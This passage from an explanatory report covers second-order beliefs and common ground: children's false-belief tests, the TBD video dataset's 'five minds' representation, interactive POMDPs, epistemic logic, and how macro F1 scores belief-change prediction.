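# Second-order beliefs and common ground in machine prediction: how models represent what one person believes about another's beliefs

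## What are second-order beliefs and common ground?

A second-order belief is a belief about what another person believes. If Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer, she has a first-order belief, which is about the world. If Anna thinks that Ben thinks the keys are in the drawer, she has a second-order belief. Common ground is what two people share and openly assume they share, such as the fact that they are sitting in the same room. People rely on both in ordinary life, because keeping a surprise or understanding a glance across a table requires some idea of what the other person already thinks. Since 2021, a small number of researchers have trained machine-learning systems to infer such beliefs from video of people interacting without speaking, and others have asked language models similar questions in text.

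Theory of mind is the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to oneself and others, and to use them to make sense of what people do. The term comes from primatology, where David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the theory-of-mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered no and dropped the question for a time, but child psychologists began asking when children have one. AI researchers have since borrowed the term, without much agreement on what it requires. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientists' understanding of theory of mind and engineers'. The clearest tests of theory of mind involve beliefs, because a belief can be wrong.

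### False beliefs and the tests for them

A first-order belief is false when it does not match the world. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, explain why false beliefs are useful for testing whether someone tracks other people's minds. Suppose a child knows that the chocolate is in the basket and watches a friend look for food. The child may well predict that the friend will go to the basket while thinking only of where the chocolate is. When everybody's beliefs are true, tracking the world predicts people's behaviour about as well as tracking their minds, so the two methods give different answers only when somebody is mistaken.

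The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested this in 1983. Children aged three to nine followed a story in which a character, Maxi in the best-known version, puts some chocolate in one place and leaves, and somebody moves it while he is out. The experimenter then asks the child to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they heard, against 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had lost track of the original place in only about 20% of cases. Most three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate really is, so they are not simply guessing. Psychologists call this error reality bias, as Arslan,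 Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) explain in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*.

Researchers still disagree about whether younger children understand more than the standard tasks show. Some toddlers pass before their third birthday when experimenters make the task less demanding. Infants also seem sensitive to other people's false beliefs in tests that measure their spontaneous reactions, though some attempts to replicate these results have failed. On the standard tasks, children move from failing to passing between four and six. Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, tested about 200 German children over time on two first-order false-belief tasks. At four, 38% passed one task and 42% passed the other. At five and a half, the figures were 66% and 72%.

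In 1985 Perner and Wimmer extended the false-belief test to beliefs about other people's beliefs. In their story, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Later John and Mary are each told that the van has moved to the church, but neither learns that the other has heard. The child must say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The right answer is the park, because John and Mary both know where the van is, but John doesn't know that Mary knows. A second-order belief is false when it does not match the other person's actual belief, whatever the state of the world. The question is a lot for a child to hold in mind, so experimenters guard against simple confusion. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, a study of children with autism, they asked it only of children who had first passed a memory question and a question about reality.

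Children begin to pass the ice-cream test at about seven, and a simpler test by Sullivan and colleagues at about five, according to Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*. Five seems too early, because when Osterhaus and colleagues gave a story of the simpler type to the same children twice, only 35% passed at five and a half and 65% at seven and a half. Psychologists disagree about the reason for the delay. Some think the child needs a new insight, that beliefs can be about other beliefs, while others think the child already has the concept and lacks only the memory, language and self-control needed for a more complicated story. Osterhaus and colleagues take a position between the two, that early understanding lays a foundation but a further conceptual change has to follow.

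### The apple behind the laptop

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction*, describe a scene from real video that has the same structure as these stories. A woman who thinks her partner has left the room takes an apple out of a backpack and puts it behind her laptop. He is actually standing by the door and sees her do it, but she does not notice him. The scene comes from the Triadic Belief Dynamics (TBD) dataset, which Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, recorded with 12 participants in seven everyday scenarios. The participants knew their task and the kinds of nonverbal communication they could use, but had no detailed script.

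| Whose belief, and about what | Content | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's, about the apple | It is behind the laptop | True |
| The man's, about the apple | It is behind the laptop | True |
| The woman's, about the man's belief | He thinks it is in the backpack | False: he thinks it is behind the laptop |
| The man's, about the woman's belief | She thinks it is behind the laptop | True |

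Bortoletto and colleagues spell out the woman's mistake, and the man's two beliefs follow from what he saw. If he had really left, he would have a false first-order belief (that the apple is still in the backpack), and her unchanged belief about him would be true. She would think and do the same things in both versions, so finding out whether her second-order belief is true requires checking whether he left.

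A wrong answer about this scene can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a viewer is asked where the woman thinks the man will look, and answers "behind the laptop". The apple is there, and the man believes it is there, so the viewer may have ignored both people's beliefs or may have considered only his. Arslan and colleagues faced this problem with a very similar story, in which a girl moves her brother's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while he secretly watches through the window. They used a variant, devised by other researchers, in which the children's mother then moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are away. In this version, each level of reasoning leads to a different answer. "The drawer" is correct, "the toy box" is where the brother believes the chocolate is, and "the TV stand" is where it actually is.

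Of 72 children aged five and six, 17% answered correctly. Among the wrong answers, 65% were "the toy box" and 29% "the TV stand", so most of the children who failed had reasoned about the brother's mind but did not get as far as the second-order belief. This finding is uncertain because a preliminary study of the same age group found the reverse, with about 60% of answers giving the real location. The design is still a good one, and it can be used with machines as well as children.

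### Shared belief, common ground and common knowledge

The man and the woman both know where the apple is, but this isn't common ground between them, so neither could mention it to the other without some explaining. Bart Geurts illustrates the difference with an example about emails in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know that she is coming, but neither has any reason to think the other does. If Betty instead sends one message to both of them, her visit becomes common ground, because each man knows about it and can assume that the other does too.

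The philosopher Paul Grice used the phrase "common ground" in lectures in 1967, and in 1978 Robert Stalnaker made it a technical term for what the people in a conversation treat as known to them all. Each new utterance adds to it or changes it. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in the chapter *Common Ground* of *Using Language* (1996), defines two people's common ground as, in effect, the sum of their mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people can happen to hold the same beliefs without having a common belief, which requires a view of both people and their beliefs within a single frame.

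Michael Tomasello, who studies how communication develops, uses "common ground" more broadly, to mean the shared experience on which he thinks all human communication depends. His sense suits silent video best, because people can build common ground just by looking. Fan and colleagues use his notion of joint attention, in which two people intend to attend to the same thing together and both know they are doing so. If the woman had looked up from her laptop and caught her partner's eye, the apple's hiding place could have become common ground without either of them changing their mind about where the apple was.

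Common knowledge is a stricter notion, from logic and philosophy. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of it in his book *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. In the usual formulation, let E*p* mean that everyone in a group knows some fact *p*. Common knowledge of *p*, written C*p*, is then an endless list of conditions:

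C*p* = E*p* and EE*p* and EEE*p* and so on.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *p* is the apple's real location, then E*p* (everyone knows *p*) holds in the video, but EE*p* (everyone knows that everyone knows *p*) fails because the woman does not know that the man knows *p*.

Common ground is looser than common knowledge in two ways. First, it doesn't have to be true. It can include a mistake that two people share, or something they only suppose for the sake of the conversation. Second, it doesn't require them to hold in mind the endless list of what each knows about the other's knowledge, which no one could do. Clark calls that list the best-known way of representing common ground, but also a psychological impossibility.

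### How a machine predicts a belief

In this literature, "predicting" a belief usually means inferring one that a person already has. A model takes in video or text and outputs a label for somebody's belief, but what the label describes depends on the dataset. In BOSS, a 2022 video dataset of pairs of people who have to agree on an object without speaking, the label names which of 27 objects each person has in mind in a given frame. In TBD, the label describes how somebody's belief about an object has changed, if at all. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) uses written stories like those of Wimmer and Perner, with questions such as where Oliver thinks that Jack thinks an object is. The answer is one of three or four containers, so random guessing gets a third or a quarter of the questions right.

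A program that assigns inputs to a fixed list of labels is a classifier. A typical neural-network classifier computes a score *s* for every label and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. This computation involves no claim about how people think. A classifier that outputs "he thinks it is in the backpack" may have relied on the man's line of sight or on some regularity in how the dataset's scenes were filmed.

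A model that infers beliefs from video has to combine information across frames, because a single frame with an apple behind a laptop doesn't show who saw it get there. A recurrent network does this by reading its input step by step and carrying some information forward. A widely used type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), maintains a list of numbers called the cell state. At every step, it computes how much of the old content to keep, how much of the new input to add, and how much of the result to pass on. In principle, this lets the network retain information about the man at the door until it has to label his belief.

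An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers using a training set, a collection of examples that people have already labelled. The numbers start out arbitrary, and after each batch of examples the algorithm adjusts them slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. Researchers then measure performance on a test set of examples not used in training, because a large network can score well on its training examples by memorising them. They often keep back a further portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model. Fan and colleagues reserved 26 of their 88 videos for testing and used the other 62 for training and validation.

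A good score on unseen examples rules out plain memorising, but Bloom and German's point about the chocolate in the basket applies to machines too. If every belief in a test set were true, a system could identify where each person thinks an object is by tracking only the objects. False beliefs are needed to test whether it also tracks what people believe. In TBD, 40 videos contain first-order false beliefs, but only 13 contain second-order ones.

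## How can a model store nested beliefs without an endless regress?

To predict what the woman in the apple scene thinks her partner believes, a model must store her belief about his belief separately from the apple's real location and from what he really believes. Once it does, there seems to be no reason not to add his belief about her belief about his belief, and so on. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, illustrated the regress with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband wants to go where his wife will look for him. She will look where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to look, and this reasoning has no natural end.

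Cutting off the nesting too early loses information that matters in ordinary life. In another example from the same entry, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and she glares at him. He knows he is at fault and can see that she knows it too. He still says it was his fault, because he wants her to know that he knows. After his apology, he knows that she knows that he knows he is at fault, which is three levels of knowledge.

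### What each extra level costs

"Anna thinks that Ben thinks" is a chain of order two. If nobody appears twice in a row (a belief about one's own belief adds little), then with *n* people there are *n* choices for the first place in a chain and *n* − 1 for every later place, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)^(*k*−1) chains of order *k*.

| People | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
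| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 7,290 |

Herbert Clark's encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* gives higher totals because it includes people's beliefs about their own beliefs. For the first four levels combined, its totals are 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three and 340 for four, compared with 8, 45 and 160 from the formula above.

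A computer can easily store a few thousand chains, but filling them in is harder because each chain is a complete picture of the world as one person thinks another sees it. If a model learns from labelled video, people also have to annotate every chain they want it to learn. With two people, the number of chains per level stays constant, but there is no limit to the number of levels.

### Models inside models

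One approach builds the recursion into the model. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that must act without being sure what state the world is in. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the agent's actions, how actions change the state, what the agent may observe in each state, and the rewards. The agent's belief assigns a probability to every state, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. A POMDP represents other people only as noise that makes the world less predictable.

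Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, add the other agent to the state. In their interactive POMDP, agent *i* has beliefs about pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of agent *j*. A rich model of *j* includes *j*'s own beliefs, which may in turn be about models of *i*, so the regress is now inside the definition. To make it computable, they build the levels from the bottom up. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the compact form:

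IS(*i*, 0) = S

IS(*i*, *l*) = S × M(*j*, *l* − 1), for *l* ≥ 1

Here S is the set of world states, IS(*i*, *l*) is the set of things a level-*l* agent *i* has beliefs about, and M(*j*, *l* − 1) is the set of models of *j* at levels up to *l* − 1. This report calls a level-0 belief a first-order belief. A level-1 agent can also hold second-order beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents face two doors. An agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the prize and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen for growls, which come from the right direction 85% of the time. An agent that looks one step ahead should open a door only when it is more than 90% sure the prize is there. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side make it about 97% sure. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed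 behind a random door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Agent *i* therefore needs to know whether *j* has opened a door, which depends on where *j* believes the tiger is. Creaking doors give *i* another clue, which is 90% accurate.

After each turn, *i* uses each model of *j* it considers possible to predict what *j* did. It then weighs these possibilities against what *i* itself heard. Finally, it works out what *j* probably heard and how *j* would have revised its belief. This last step repeats the procedure one level down, inside the model of *j*, and the recursion ends at level 0.

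The computation grows exponentially with the nesting level *l*, because an agent that considers up to M models at each level must solve on the order of M^*l* ordinary POMDPs, which are themselves very hard. The cut-off also means the agent may fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply. No agent can avoid this by modelling everything, since it would have to model the other agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

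A model need not use the same depth of nesting for everybody. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) proposes a branching tree of modelled people in which each branch has its own limit: the smaller of the reasoner's own capacity for nesting and the capacity the reasoner attributes to the other person. The tree also stops growing when another level would improve the explanation of someone's behaviour too little to justify adding it. The idea is attractive because most people would reason differently about a toddler and a poker player. A working program shows that the formal theory is coherent, but experiments on people have not yet tested it.

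### Tracking what a teacher thinks a learner knows

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) avoids most of the computation by using an interactive POMDP only to track beliefs, without solving it for the best plan. In the paper's task, a person teaches a software learner to sort cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. A rule picks one of these features and assigns one value to each bin (red to the first and blue to the second, say), while cards with the third value can go in either. There are 24 possible rules. The teacher places a card, the software displays a statement about what it has inferred, and they continue until the teacher thinks the software knows the rule.

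Teachers can easily misjudge what the software has inferred. Someone teaching the red-and-blue rule may keep placing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out shape or number. The software stores a probability for each rule, along with several models of the teacher that assume different strengths of such biases. It shifts probability towards the models that best predict the cards the teacher places. Each model includes an estimate of what the teacher thinks the software knows, which is a second-order belief. When this estimate differs enough from what the software has inferred, the software displays a correction. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule concerns shape, but that fill is still possible.

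Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught three versions of the learner. Only the full version modelled the teacher. For a fair comparison, the other two also sometimes displayed two statements, one when the full version would have done so and the other at random moments. After two-statement feedback, teachers chose more informative cards with the full version than with either alternative. This comparison excluded the random version's earliest feedback, which came when informative cards were still plentiful. After one-statement feedback, the full version did significantly better than the random version but not the other one.

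Teachers also rated the full version's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each alternative. But they were no more confident that the full version was learning, and their sessions with it were no shorter. Many said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

The study is decent evidence that tracking a second-order belief can help in a world of 24 rules and two hand-written biases, but weaker evidence that the software tracked the belief correctly. When the teacher was simulated and biased, the software ended up assigning a probability of 0.99 to the right model. With real people, the study measured how they taught but had no direct record of what they thought the learner knew at each step to compare with the software's estimate.

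### A finite way to state an endless list

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, deals with the regress quite differently. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that common knowledge satisfies a single equation:

C*p* = E(*p* and C*p*)

A fact is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. This definition refers to itself, and repeatedly substituting it for the words "common knowledge" inside it produces each level of the endless list: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Clark describes a similar form for common ground, in which each person has the information that *p* and that this very statement is true.

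A computer can check such a statement without going through the levels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. There are four possible situations: both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Alice can't rule out that only Bob is muddy. If only Bob were muddy, he would see that Alice was clean and couldn't rule out that neither of them was muddy.

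A link joins any two situations that one of the children can't tell apart. The four situations and their links determine what the children know about each other's knowledge at every level, so no level has to be stored separately. Both children know that somebody is muddy, because this is true in every situation one link away from the real one. They do not both know that they both know it, because two links lead to the situation in which neither is muddy. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the real one by any number of links. When their father announces to both of them together that at least one child is muddy, the "neither" situation is removed and the fact becomes common knowledge. If he had told each child secretly, nothing would have changed, since they both knew it already.

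This is the most elegant solution, but it is hard to apply to people on video because somebody has to list the possible situations and specify which ones each person can tell apart, and a camera records neither. Common knowledge is also very hard to achieve. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will attack only if each is certain that the other will attack too, and who can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but no number of messages produces common knowledge, so they never attack. People who agree to meet for lunch under much the same conditions usually turn up, so a model of people needs something looser than C.

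### Stopping at two

The simplest solution is to choose a depth and stop there. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, do this in ExploreToM, a program that generates stories for testing language models. At each point in a story, its state has three parts:

state = (*ws*, *b*₁, *b*₂)

Here *ws* is the state of the world, *b*₁ holds everyone's first-order beliefs and *b*₂ their second-order beliefs. Every action in a story is a rule for updating all three. When Beth leaves the kitchen, *ws* changes so that she is no longer there. In *b*₁, everyone who was in the kitchen now believes she has left, and everyone else still believes she is there. In *b*₂, those who were in the kitchen believe the others there know she has left and people elsewhere don't, while people elsewhere believe that no one's beliefs have changed.

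Earlier story generators assumed that if one person saw an action, everyone else present knew they had seen it. ExploreToM also allows secret witnesses, so it can represent the apple scene. When the man secretly watches the woman hide the apple, his entry in *b*₁ changes, but her entry for him in *b*₂ does not.

For five people and one object, the state needs one entry for the world, five for first-order beliefs and 20 for beliefs about one another's beliefs. The program reads the correct answers from this state, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement. However, Sclar and colleagues had to write the update rules by hand, which limits the kinds of action a story can include. The state also doesn't record third-order beliefs or common ground.

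### The five minds

Fan and colleagues also stop at two levels, but they add a place for what is shared. For two people at time *t*, their representation is:

M*ₜ* = {m1, m2, m12, m21, m^c}

The slots m1 and m2 contain what each person believes. The slot m12 contains what person 1 believes about person 2's mind, and m21 the reverse. The last slot, m^c, is the common mind, which contains what the two share openly. Each slot is a set of objects paired with their attributes, such as a location in three dimensions:

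m = {(*o*ᵢ, A(*o*ᵢ))}

This format can represent two kinds of ignorance that Gurney and Marsella say informal accounts tend to confuse. If the man has never come across the apple, it is missing from his set, but if he has a false belief about where it is, it is in his set with the wrong location. The format can represent only beliefs about objects, so it can't include a belief about why the woman hid the apple. A later section covers how a program fills the slots from video.

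Fan and colleagues justify the common mind mainly by arguing that people by default reason no more than one or two levels deep, and then rely on a common mind instead. For the limit on depth they cite a 2004 economic model of how people play games. This is rather indirect evidence about two people sharing a room, because a player's depth of strategic reasoning need not match what someone can take in at a glance. The argument also concerns only what people do by default. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground, defined mutual belief with three levels, but thought that "spies or deceptive intimates" might differ at the fourth.

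Deception is common in the TBD videos. In one, a man hides another man's teddy bear while the owner is out of the room. When the owner comes back and can't find it, the first man spreads his hands as if he had no idea where it was. If this works, the owner has a false belief about the first man's belief, which the five minds can store. The first man's belief that he has fooled the owner is third-order, and the five minds have no slot for it.

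However, the waiter's apology doesn't show that people often work through long chains. According to the encyclopedia's entry on common ground, this type of argument shows which beliefs people would be entitled to form, not that they form them. Two levels is probably a reasonable limit for most scenes in which people cooperate, but too low for scenes in which somebody is keeping up a pretence.

Even if people never reasoned beyond two levels of belief, that would justify only the first four slots. The fifth, m^c, needs a separate argument because it would be redundant if a program could work it out from the other four.

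### Two people and a pane of glass

Suppose two people sit in adjoining rooms with a window between them, and both can see a cup on a table. The window is ordinary glass, but each has heard that it is one-way glass and that only their own side can see through. Each sees the other looking at the cup, but they never make eye contact, and each believes that the other can't see them. By contrast, suppose two people sit across a table from each other, look at a cup between them and then make eye contact.

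| | Across the table | Through the glass |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | The cup is on the table | The cup is on the table |
| m2 | The cup is on the table | The cup is on the table |
| m12 | The cup is on the table | The cup is on the table |
| m21 | The cup is on the table | The cup is on the table |
| What 1 thinks 2 believes about 1's mind (no slot) | 1 believes the cup is on the table | Nothing about the cup |
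| m^c | The cup is on the table | Empty |

The first four slots (m1, m2, m12 and m21) hold the same true beliefs in both scenes. Yet the cup's location is common ground across the table but not through the glass, where each person would be startled if the other mentioned it. Since a formula can't give two different outputs for the same inputs, m^c cannot be computed from these four slots. A third level of slots would distinguish these two scenes but would fail for a slightly more elaborate misunderstanding, and the generals' messages show that the same problem arises at any depth.

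If common ground consists of shared beliefs, anything in m^c must also be in the other four slots, so a program could use those slots to rule out mistakes. To decide what belongs in m^c, the program also needs evidence about what happened between the two people. Fan and colleagues use joint attention as that evidence. Their dataset labels 204 changes to the common mind, all during joint attention and none while one person only follows the other's gaze or while the two are not interacting.

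This resembles David Lewis's approach to the regress, in which common knowledge rests on a public event, such as a spoken agreement, that indicates to everyone both the fact and that everyone has witnessed the event. It also fits Halpern and Moses's result that a fact can become common knowledge only if something changes for every member of the group at the same moment. So the case for a separate slot is good, and stronger than the argument from people's limited depth of reasoning.

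### What one slot leaves out

Tying the common mind, m^c, to joint attention means it can contain a belief that neither person holds. Suppose the couple had looked at the apple in the backpack together before the woman moved it, so that m^c placed it there. She then moves it behind the laptop while he secretly watches. Both now believe it is behind the laptop, but there has been no further joint attention, so under the pattern in the labels m^c still places it in the backpack. This is defensible if common ground means what they could still talk about as though it were settled, but wrong if it means what they both believe, and m^c has no way to mark the difference.

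A single slot also can't represent a disagreement about what is shared. Suppose Ben waves to Anna across a street and thinks she has seen him, but she was looking past him. Ben takes his presence to be common ground and Anna doesn't. Halpern and Moses prove that if one member of a group knows that a fact is common knowledge, then it is, so strict common knowledge avoids this problem. But a belief that something is shared can be false, so a model meant to capture Ben's mistake needs one common mind for Ben and another for Anna.

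The slot also lacks the internal structure of the C operator. C*p* implies that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows *p*, and so on to any depth, but listing an apple in m^c implies none of this unless the designer adds a rule. The encyclopedia's entry on common ground raises a similar objection to theories that treat common ground as a container of information, since two people could happen to have the same information without its being common ground. Only the slot's label marks its contents as shared, so if a program wrongly puts the cup in m^c in the one-way glass scene, the error cannot be detected from the five slots.

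Fan and colleagues define the representation for two people, but in larger groups, different people share different things. In Clark's example from *Hamlet*, Polonius hides behind a wall hanging with Gertrude's knowledge but not Hamlet's, so the audience has to keep track of separate common ground for each pair of characters. Five people form 26 groups of two or more, and a full version of the model would need a common mind for each group.

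## How are changes in belief classified and scored?

In the task that Fan and colleagues set on TBD, a program that uses the five minds only has to track changes in belief, not describe everything each person believes at every moment. For each object, it gives every mind one of four labels, depending on whether and how the belief about that object has just changed. Nearly all the correct labels are "no change", so the results depend heavily on the scoring method.

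### Recording and labelling the videos

The 88 videos contain 109,331 frames, or about 73 minutes at 25 frames per second, so the average video lasts about 50 seconds. Depth-sensing cameras filmed each scene from outside, and both people wore glasses that recorded what was in front of them. Only one pair of glasses also tracked the wearer's eyes, so a model has to infer the other person's gaze from the images.

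Seven volunteers labelled the videos after short tutorials, using both the outside view and the views from the glasses, and at least one expert checked their work. The labels reflect what a careful viewer would infer, because beliefs can't be filmed directly. Fan and colleagues accept that perfect labels are impossible in a task like this, and they do not report how often the annotators agreed.

The annotators also divided the videos into three types of communication event:

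- **No communication** (48.56% of events): the two people are not interacting.
- **Attention following** (32.51%): one person observes the other, but not the reverse.
- **Joint attention** (18.93%): both people knowingly attend to the same thing together.

### Four labels for a change

The labels for belief dynamics, with examples based on the apple scene, are:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
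| Occur | The person becomes aware of an object at some location | He notices an apple in the backpack for the first time |
| Disappear | The person loses track of where the object is | He opens the backpack and the apple is gone |
| Update | The person learns that the object's location has changed | He sees her move the apple |
| Null | Nothing changes | He goes on thinking that the apple is in the backpack |

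Some sequences of labels make no sense. For example, Fan and colleagues treat two "occur" labels in a row as invalid, because nobody can become newly aware of an object they are already tracking.

In the apple scene, the woman is person 1 and the man is person 2. Suppose both know at the start that the apple is in the backpack, and that this is common ground. The next table applies the definitions to the moment when the apple goes behind the laptop, in the real scene and in two variations.

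| Mind | He watches unseen (the real scene) | He has left the room | They look at the apple together |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1: her belief | Update | Update | Update |
| m2: his belief | Update | Null | Update |
| m12: her belief about his mind | Null | Null | Update |
| m21: his belief about her mind | Update | Null | Update |
| m^c: the common mind | Null | Null | Update |

In the real scene, the man's secret watching counts as attention following. He changes his mind about the apple and about what she believes. Her belief about his mind is labeled "null" because it stays the same, even though the change in his belief makes it false.

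Many mistakes about other people's minds arise when the other person learns something and we don't notice. The opposite mistake is also possible. If Ben points out some keys to Anna and wrongly thinks she has seen them, his belief about her mind changes, so the label is "occur", but his new belief is false. TBD appears to contain few mistakes like Ben's, if any. Bortoletto and colleagues counted the labels in the five-frame clips they used for training and testing, and found that all 95 labels marking a second-order false belief were "null", as were 376 of the 385 marking a first-order one. A program that always answered "null" would therefore get all 95 second-order cases right.

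The label for m12 is "null" whether the man is watching or has left, although the woman's belief about him is false if he is watching and true if he has left. To detect her mistake, a program has to compare the labels for different minds and find that m2 changed while m12 did not. It also has to store that result, because a frame later, when nothing is moving, all five labels are "null" even though she is still wrong about him.

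In the version in which he leaves, he has a false belief about the apple. He presumably also still thinks that she thinks it is in the backpack, so his second-order belief would be false too. The same could be said of most scenes in which somebody moves an object without another person seeing. Yet Fan and colleagues find second-order false beliefs in only about a third as many videos as first-order ones, so they probably counted second-order cases more narrowly than the definition allows.

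### How rare the changes are

Adding up Fan and colleagues' counts for the three types of event gives about 142,400 labels for each mind:

| Mind | Occur | Disappear | Update | Null | Share that are changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 100 | 11 | 1,226 | 141,106 | 0.94% |
| m2 | 86 | 4 | 1,239 | 141,105 | 0.93% |
| m12 | 56 | 13 | 418 | 141,905 | 0.34% |
| m21 | 54 | 7 | 531 | 141,812 | 0.42% |
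| m^c | 32 | 6 | 166 | 142,191 | 0.14% |

People can change their minds about an object on their own, but they usually need to observe somebody to change their minds about what that person believes. Consistent with this, only 6 of the 1,079 changes to second-order beliefs happen during "no communication" events, although these events account for more than half of the labels. The rate of change in second-order beliefs is 0.6% during attention following and 1.2% during joint attention. Recognising the type of event therefore helps considerably in predicting m12, m21 and m^c, even before a program considers any particular object.

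### Precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of labels a program gets right, is almost useless here because a program that always answered "null" would be 99.1% accurate for m1 and 99.9% for m^c.

Fan and colleagues instead use measures that treat each label separately. For the label "update", a true positive (TP) is a real update that the program labels correctly. A false positive (FP) is something else that it labels "update", and a false negative (FN) is a real update that it misses. Then:

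precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 20 real updates, and a program uses the label ten times and is right five times. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.33. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is, so a program can't get a high score by predicting updates everywhere or by predicting only the one it is surest of.

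Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels. In m1, "disappear" has 11 cases and "null" has 141,106, but each label's F1 score has a weight of one quarter.

One program always answers "null". For m1, the precision of "null" is 0.991 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.995. The program never predicts the other three labels, so each has an F1 of 0 by the usual convention. The macro F1 is 0.995 / 4, or about 0.25.

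The other program picks one of the four labels at random, with equal probability. If a label makes up a share *p* of the data, its precision is *p* and its recall is 1/4, so:

F1 = 2 × *p* × ¼ / (*p* + ¼)

For m1, this gives an F1 of 0.40 for "null", 0.017 for "update" and close to zero for the other classes, so the macro F1 is about 0.10. This matches the chance scores Fan and colleagues report, which are between 0.100 and 0.104 for each of the five minds.

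The more demanding comparison is therefore 0.25, not the chance score of 0.10. A simple neural network that Fan and colleagues used for comparison scores exactly 0.250 on m^c, so it may have learned only to answer "null". They also report macro precision, the average precision across the four labels, but it does not distinguish the two programs, since both score about 0.25.

These figures depend on the mix of labels. Bortoletto and colleagues' test set of 1,361 clips has far more changes. For m1, 48 clips are labelled "occur", none "disappear", 731 "update" and 582 "null". If the average covers all four labels, the m1 score is 0.15 for always answering "null", 0.17 for always answering "update" and 0.18 for random guessing. For m12, where "null" is still the most common label, always answering "null" scores 0.22 and guessing scores 0.16. Bortoletto and colleagues print Fan and colleagues'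 chance scores of about 0.10 beside their own results, which makes chance look lower than it is on this test set.

Macro F1 is still a reasonable choice, because the changes make the task interesting and get three-quarters of the weight. However, a few rare cases can have a large effect on the score. Bortoletto and colleagues' test set contains only one "disappear" for m21. Labelling that clip correctly, with no false alarms elsewhere, would raise the macro F1 for m21 by 0.25 and the average over all five minds by 0.05. The test set has no "disappear" examples for m1, so it is unclear how to score that class. A program that labelled every m1 clip correctly would score 1 if the average left "disappear" out and 0.75 if it counted it as zero.

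Scoring each mind separately also doesn't measure whether the five answers are consistent with each other. Four labels for five minds allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, many of which are hard to make sense of. For instance, if the common mind (m^c) contains only what both people believe, an apple can't newly appear there while neither person has ever been aware of it. A program that outputs such a combination loses marks only for the individual labels it gets wrong.

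### Belief change in conversations and stories

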